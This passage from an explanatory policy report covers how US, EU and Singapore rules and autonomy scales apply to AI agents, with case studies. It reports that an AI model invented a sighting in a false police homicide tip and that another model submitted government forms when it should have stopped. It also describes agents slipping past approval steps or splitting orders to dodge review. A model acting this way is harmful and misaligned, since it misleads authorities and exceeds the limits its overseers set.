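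Under the FDA's usual approach, an agent that phones a clinic to move an appointment is probably not a medical device. An agent that reads a patient's continuous glucose monitor and changes the insulin dose would be one, even if it never used language. It would also rank at the top of the paper's scale of activity. A general agent might do both jobs for the same patient. The FDA classifies each function separately, which works well when a maker can list the functions in advance but less well when the agent combines them while it is running.

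Many device makers will build on another company's model, and the FDA asks how they could detect and respond to changes in that model, for example through contracts or technical controls. An update to the model could change how an agent plans its work even if the device maker has changed nothing. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with it, which device makers could cite in their own applications.

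Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain how its risk grid relates to the FDA's three existing device classes, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The maker of an autonomous medical agent can therefore tell that the FDA considers the agent riskier than an information tool, but not what extra testing it would need.

### When Colorado's decision law reaches the ranking agent

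Colorado's SB 26-189 will apply to the third agent from January 1, 2027, if its ranking materially influences an employment decision. Suppose 200 people apply for a job in Denver, and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications the agent ranked highest. The ranking has eliminated the other 180 applicants, so the employer must give them the same notice, explanation and chance of review that a landlord must give a rejected tenant. The law would not apply if the recruiter ignored the ranking and read all 200 applications, or if the agent only sorted them by job opening.

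The law can apply even if the agent doesn't converse with anyone or act without supervision, but more autonomy would make the case easier to prove. If the agent sent the 180 rejections itself, the employer could hardly argue that the agent's ranking was a minor factor.

When a customer intends to use a general-purpose agent for hiring decisions that its terms prohibit, it is unclear whether the law's exclusion still applies, as with the landlord's general chatbot. But the exclusion is written for technology that gives consumers content, so it seems to fit a chatbot better than an agent that moves 180 applications into a reject folder.

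| Rule | Agent that phones a restaurant | Agent that submits web forms | Agent that ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice to outsiders, Article 50(1) | Yes | Probably, if someone is likely to read and answer the form | None to applicants |
| EU high-risk status | No | No, unless it has a listed purpose | Yes, if sold for hiring |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No | No, unless its output influences a covered decision about someone | Yes, if the ranking influences the decision |

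The rule triggered by interaction covers the agent whose mistakes matter least but not the ranking agent, which can lose somebody a job. The rules triggered by decisions cover the ranking agent even though it does not converse with people. They can still miss serious actions by the form-filling agent, which might tick the wrong box and cancel its user's health insurance. Colorado's law would not help, because the insurer did not use the agent to make a decision about the customer. Telling the insurer that the form came from an AI would not restore the policy either.

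### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident in a report on October 9. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as describing the model's assignment as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages." Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

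One of the random pages was about a homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the website gave no description of the perpetrator.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

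The American laws on chatbots and automated decisions fit this incident poorly. California's bot law applies only when a bot is selling something or seeking votes, and the model was doing neither. The police were not consumers under the Maine or Utah laws. A law like Colorado's would not have applied either, because nobody made a consequential decision about a person. A negligent misrepresentation claim like Moffatt's would also have failed, because the police never relied on the tip or lost money because of it.

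The EU's disclosure duty comes closest. If the police force had been in Hamburg, the duty would have fallen on Anthropic as the provider, because investigators were likely to read the tip and might have answered it. The European Commission exempts testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, as a test on other people's live websites seems to. Anthropic could reply that it had never put this internal testing tool into service. The Commission's examples on crime reporting don't settle the matter, because they all involve AI that receives reports, such as a police chatbot for the public.

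High-risk status would probably not have applied. Law enforcement is one of the areas in Annex III, but trying out tasks on random webpages is not a listed use.

Disclosure would have helped the police somewhat. If the tip had been labeled at the top as written by an AI agent acting for Anthropic, they could have rejected it without relying on a spam filter and alerted the company the same day. The benefit would grow with the number of such tips. Suppose agents send a police force 50 false tips a week, and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. If the tips were labeled and officers could dismiss each one in a minute, the total would be 50 minutes.

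But a label would not have made the tip true or stopped the model from sending it. The EU duty to disclose at key steps would not have stopped it either, because it only reminds the people in charge that they are dealing with AI, which Anthropic's staff already knew, and doesn't make the agent wait for their approval. Banning form submissions or having a person approve each one would have addressed the cause more directly. Instructions alone might not be enough, however. Fortune reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Turning off internet access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

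### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that was doing what its users wanted. The agent, an optional assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

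The shopping agent allegedly posed as a human to Amazon's servers, whereas a chatbot that poses as a human salesperson deceives a person. If only software handled the order, the EU's disclosure duty would probably not require the agent to identify itself to Amazon. Amazon's reason for wanting identification also differs from a consumer's, because a shop that can recognize agents can refuse to serve them.

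In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under that decision, a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly given that third party their passwords.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping assistant. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never accessed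 Amazon's.

The statute applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers, and the California claim failed for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

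The tribunal in *Moffatt* likewise refused to treat software as a separate person, but it held the company behind the chatbot responsible, whereas the appeals court attributed the assistant's access to the user. The two results are compatible because Air Canada used its chatbot for its own purposes, while Comet's users used the assistant for theirs. The appeals court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort. Neither result depended on how humanlike the system was. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that courts may now examine closely how much an agent's supplier does for its users, and that at some undefined point the law could treat the supplier as the one acting.

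On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court turned down Amazon's latest request on September 10 and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

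Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Constantin notes that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law in both disputes. The appeals court had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

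Contract terms can therefore require an agent to identify itself to a machine, which the EU's disclosure duty probably does not. They apply whether or not the agent talks. But each website can write its own terms, and the user may be the one who breaks them. Goldman warns that people could unintentionally face serious legal exposure unless they check that every service they visit permits what they are doing.

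## Proposals to grade agents by autonomy and consequence

Current rules mostly depend on whom an agent deals with, what its maker sells it for, or whether it influences certain decisions. A form-filling agent that cancels its user's health insurance by mistake can fall outside all of them. Several researchers and the government of Singapore have proposed grading agents instead by how much they do on their own and how much harm they could cause.

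Graded scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. SAE's driving levels are the best-known descendant, but they cover a single task, whereas one agent might perform tasks with very different consequences, such as booking a table and deleting a database.

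### Five levels named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. It also distinguishes autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, so a program whose only tool is a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised.

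| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and acts, but asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approve, reject or supply a password |
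| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks the user. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report before writing it, while a Level 4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation.

The names can confuse people who know other scales. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user when the AI is in charge of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it.

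Feng and colleagues suggest that a government body, nonprofit or company could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case," which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own tests. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

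### A profile with four scores

A regulator cannot tell from an agent's autonomy level what it could damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore score agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. One is autonomy, for which they adapt SAE's scale. The others are efficacy, or how much the agent can affect its environment; goal complexity, or how elaborate a goal it can pursue; and generality, or how many kinds of task it can handle.

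The efficacy score combines the agent's power with the environment it acts in. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. An agent with limited power scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it affects the world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. Each of the two higher grades of power adds a point, so an agent with near-complete control of a physical environment scores 5.

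AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older language model with access to tools, both score 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate a computer. A Waymo robotaxi scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality because it only drives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each score to a different kind of oversight. Periodic review may be enough at autonomy level 1, whereas level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent. Agents with high efficacy need stronger safety measures and impact assessments. Complex goals make an agent harder to check, because a tester can compare a summary with one that a person wrote but can't easily judge a plan that takes months to carry out. High generality suggests that rules for a single industry will not be enough.

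### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from May and reflects comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

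The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, much like the FDA's two axes for medical AI. An agent's impact could be greater if it can see sensitive data, change records instead of only reading them, or do things that are hard to reverse. Errors become more likely if the agent is more autonomous, its task is more complex, or it reads untrusted material on the web.

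The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, citing Feng and colleagues. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can step in at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the agent's actions afterward.

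IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and counts sending messages and making payments as irreversible. It also wants companies to enforce limits through the system itself where possible, because an agent may forget a written instruction or be tricked into ignoring it. For example, a company can prevent its agent from deleting files by withholding the permission to do so.

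One of the framework's case studies is about Dayos, a software company whose agent handles technical support requests. Dayos grades each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to fix it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

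### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated instead on how a computer system can recognize an agent and check what it is allowed to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out a project on this in a February draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses.

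NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Many people now give an agent their own login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, told NIST that this is the same as giving someone else your password. If something goes wrong, the logs may not show whether the person or the agent did it.

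NIST recommends giving agents narrow, short-lived permissions and building on existing protocols. It acknowledges that consumer agents are a harder case, because a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October, and NIST plans an online resource hub and further publications. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identities of its own AI agents.

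Autonomy matters more in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's controls. It recommends that the organization shut the activity down, check its containment before letting the agent resume, and notify the government.

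### One purchasing agent on each scale

Suppose there are two versions of an agent that keeps an office stocked. Both use the same model and tools to track supplies, compare prices and prepare about 40 orders a month, worth $2,000 in total. The office manager can read the log and switch off either version. In the first version, the manager approves or rejects every order. In the second, the agent can spend up to $2,000 a month without asking, then stops.

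None of these schemes grades this exact agent, so the table applies their definitions to it.

| Scheme | Every order approved | Monthly budget, no approval | Oversight for the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer | Good monitoring tools and a reliable off-switch |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 3, efficacy 2 | Autonomy 4, efficacy about 3 | Continuous monitoring and a way to override the agent |
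| IMDA | Second of four degrees | Fourth of four degrees | Audits, automated alerts, and approval for risky orders |
| NIST | No grade | No grade | Its own credentials, limited to the budget and the task |

The second version is no more skilled than the first, but its efficacy is higher because it places binding orders itself, whereas the first can affect the world only through the manager. It doesn't handle physical objects, so it fits none of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three environments neatly, but they give Claude with tools a score of 3. Its goal may also be slightly more complex, since it must decide which purchases can wait until next month. Its generality is unchanged.

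Feng and colleagues would put the first version one step below full autonomy because the agent does all the planning, while IMDA would put it in the second-lowest category because a person approves every payment. A law that attached duties to "Level 4" would therefore have to specify which scale applied.

Agents at the same level can also receive very different amounts of supervision. If the second agent could ask the manager for more money when its budget ran out, it would be at Level 4, like the first, even though the manager might give only one approval a month instead of 40.

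IMDA's framework also allows the manager to approve only purchases above a certain amount. Suppose 36 of the 40 orders cost $25 and the other four cost $275. With a threshold of $100, the manager would review four orders instead of 40 but still check $1,100 of the $2,000. The agent could avoid review by splitting a $275 order into three smaller ones, so the company would also need the monthly cap.

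### Can a maker declare a low level?

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by its design, so their scale has the same weakness as SAE's when a law relies on it. A maker that wants lighter legal duties can describe its agent as one that always seeks approval.

One option is for an outside body to certify an agent's level of autonomy, provided the certifier can test the claimed level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation," in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses the pass mark, a tester gives it more help in each new round, starting with approvals and then advice. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

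This test partly measures competence. An agent that orders without asking but often buys the wrong ink would fail the first round, and might pass only after a tester had corrected its choices. It would then get a low autonomy level, although in a real office it would spend money unsupervised. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, suggest inspecting the agent's code instead, which could show whether the program has to stop for approval before it pays. Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not capture how an agent and its user interact. A certifier could inspect the code for an approval step and then test whether the agent can get around it.

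An approval step also does little if nobody uses it properly. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a purchasing agent could remain at Level 4 while a second agent approved all its orders. A law based on this scale would have to require a human approver.

Human approvers can become careless. NIST warns of "consent fatigue," in which people who get too many requests click "allow" just to keep the work moving. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. If a purchasing agent prepares 240 orders in six months and gets 5% of them wrong, about 12 will be mistakes, so a manager who has rejected none is probably not reading the orders.

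### When the level changes

A car can move between SAE levels during a trip, and an agent's level can change too. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's case studies, lets users or organizations choose how much it may do without approval in each project. An office manager going on vacation might switch off approvals for two weeks. New tools can also change an agent's level, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them.

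Certificates deal with this by stating a maximum level. A maker that offers a setting with no approvals needs a Level 5 certificate, even if most customers never use that setting. This could be unfair to a maker whose customers nearly all choose close supervision. A legislature could reduce this unfairness by basing the maker's duties on the highest setting it offers and the customer's duties on the setting in use. The agent's log would need to record which setting applied to each order.

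The level can also change during a task, for example when an agent hands part of its work to other agents. IMDA recommends permissions that expire and can't be passed between agents, so a helper agent could not inherit the purchasing agent's right to spend. IMDA's default is to refuse an action if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

### Stakes that nobody knows in advance

The hardest objection concerns general-purpose agents. A maker that doesn't know whether customers will use its agent to buy paper or manage a pension cannot say how much harm a mistake would do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that their efficacy scores are only rough guides until someone examines the particular deployment.

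One reply is to limit the stakes instead of predicting them. With a hard cap, the purchasing agent can waste at most $2,000 of the office's money in a month, whatever it buys. In a case study of payroll software by the company Terminal 3, the human resources director authorizes each monthly run in advance and caps the total transfer, instead of approving every payment. Secure hardware blocks any action outside that authorization and records the attempt.

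A cap on spending does not limit every kind of harm. The agent could order a dangerous chemical for $30, or start a free trial that commits the office to a three-year contract. A list of permitted suppliers would help with the chemical, and mandatory approval for new contracts would help with the trial. Like Dayos's rules, these apply to actions, so a company can write them without knowing everything customers will ask the agent to do. But they work only if the system can recognize an irreversible action, which Feng and colleagues consider hard to do reliably.

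Permissions are also harder to define for an agent that operates a web browser, because it can do almost anything a person could do there. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent might exploit a security flaw or use a forgotten password to gain more access.

A developer could also train its models to fail a task rather than work around a limit. If the purchasing agent had $10 left and the office needed $40 of paper, this rule would require it to let the office go without paper, even if it had found a company card number in an old email. A model trained this way could still break the rule, so the office would be wise to keep the spending cap.

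### Identifying the responsible person

These proposals give little weight to whether an agent seems human, but IMDA and NIST would still have agents identify themselves, to establish who is responsible. IMDA wants each agent's identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, with a record of whether the agent was acting independently or for someone else. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's project would examine how to trace an action to the agent and then to the person who authorized it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a similar framework, in which users can restrict what they delegate while keeping a clear chain of accountability.

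Suppose the purchasing agent orders 400 chairs instead of 40. If it used the manager's password, the supplier's records would show that the manager placed the order. If it had its own credentials, they could show that an agent placed the order for the office under the manager's authority, with a $2,000 limit. The supplier's software could then reject the order, or an employee could call the manager. A notice that said only "This order was placed by AI" would not tell the supplier the limit or whom to call.

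This kind of disclosure is useful even when no human reads it, so it could cover the machine-to-machine exchanges that the EU's disclosure duty leaves out. But shops could use it to turn agents away, as Amazon has tried to do. A legislature that required agents to identify themselves would have to decide whether shops may refuse them.

Identification also does not determine who should pay for the 360 unwanted chairs, since the manager may have typed the wrong number or the agent may have misread the right one. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, draws a parallel with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer at higher levels of autonomy. Under that approach, a manager who approved an order for 400 chairs would bear more of the loss than one whose agent ordered them without asking.
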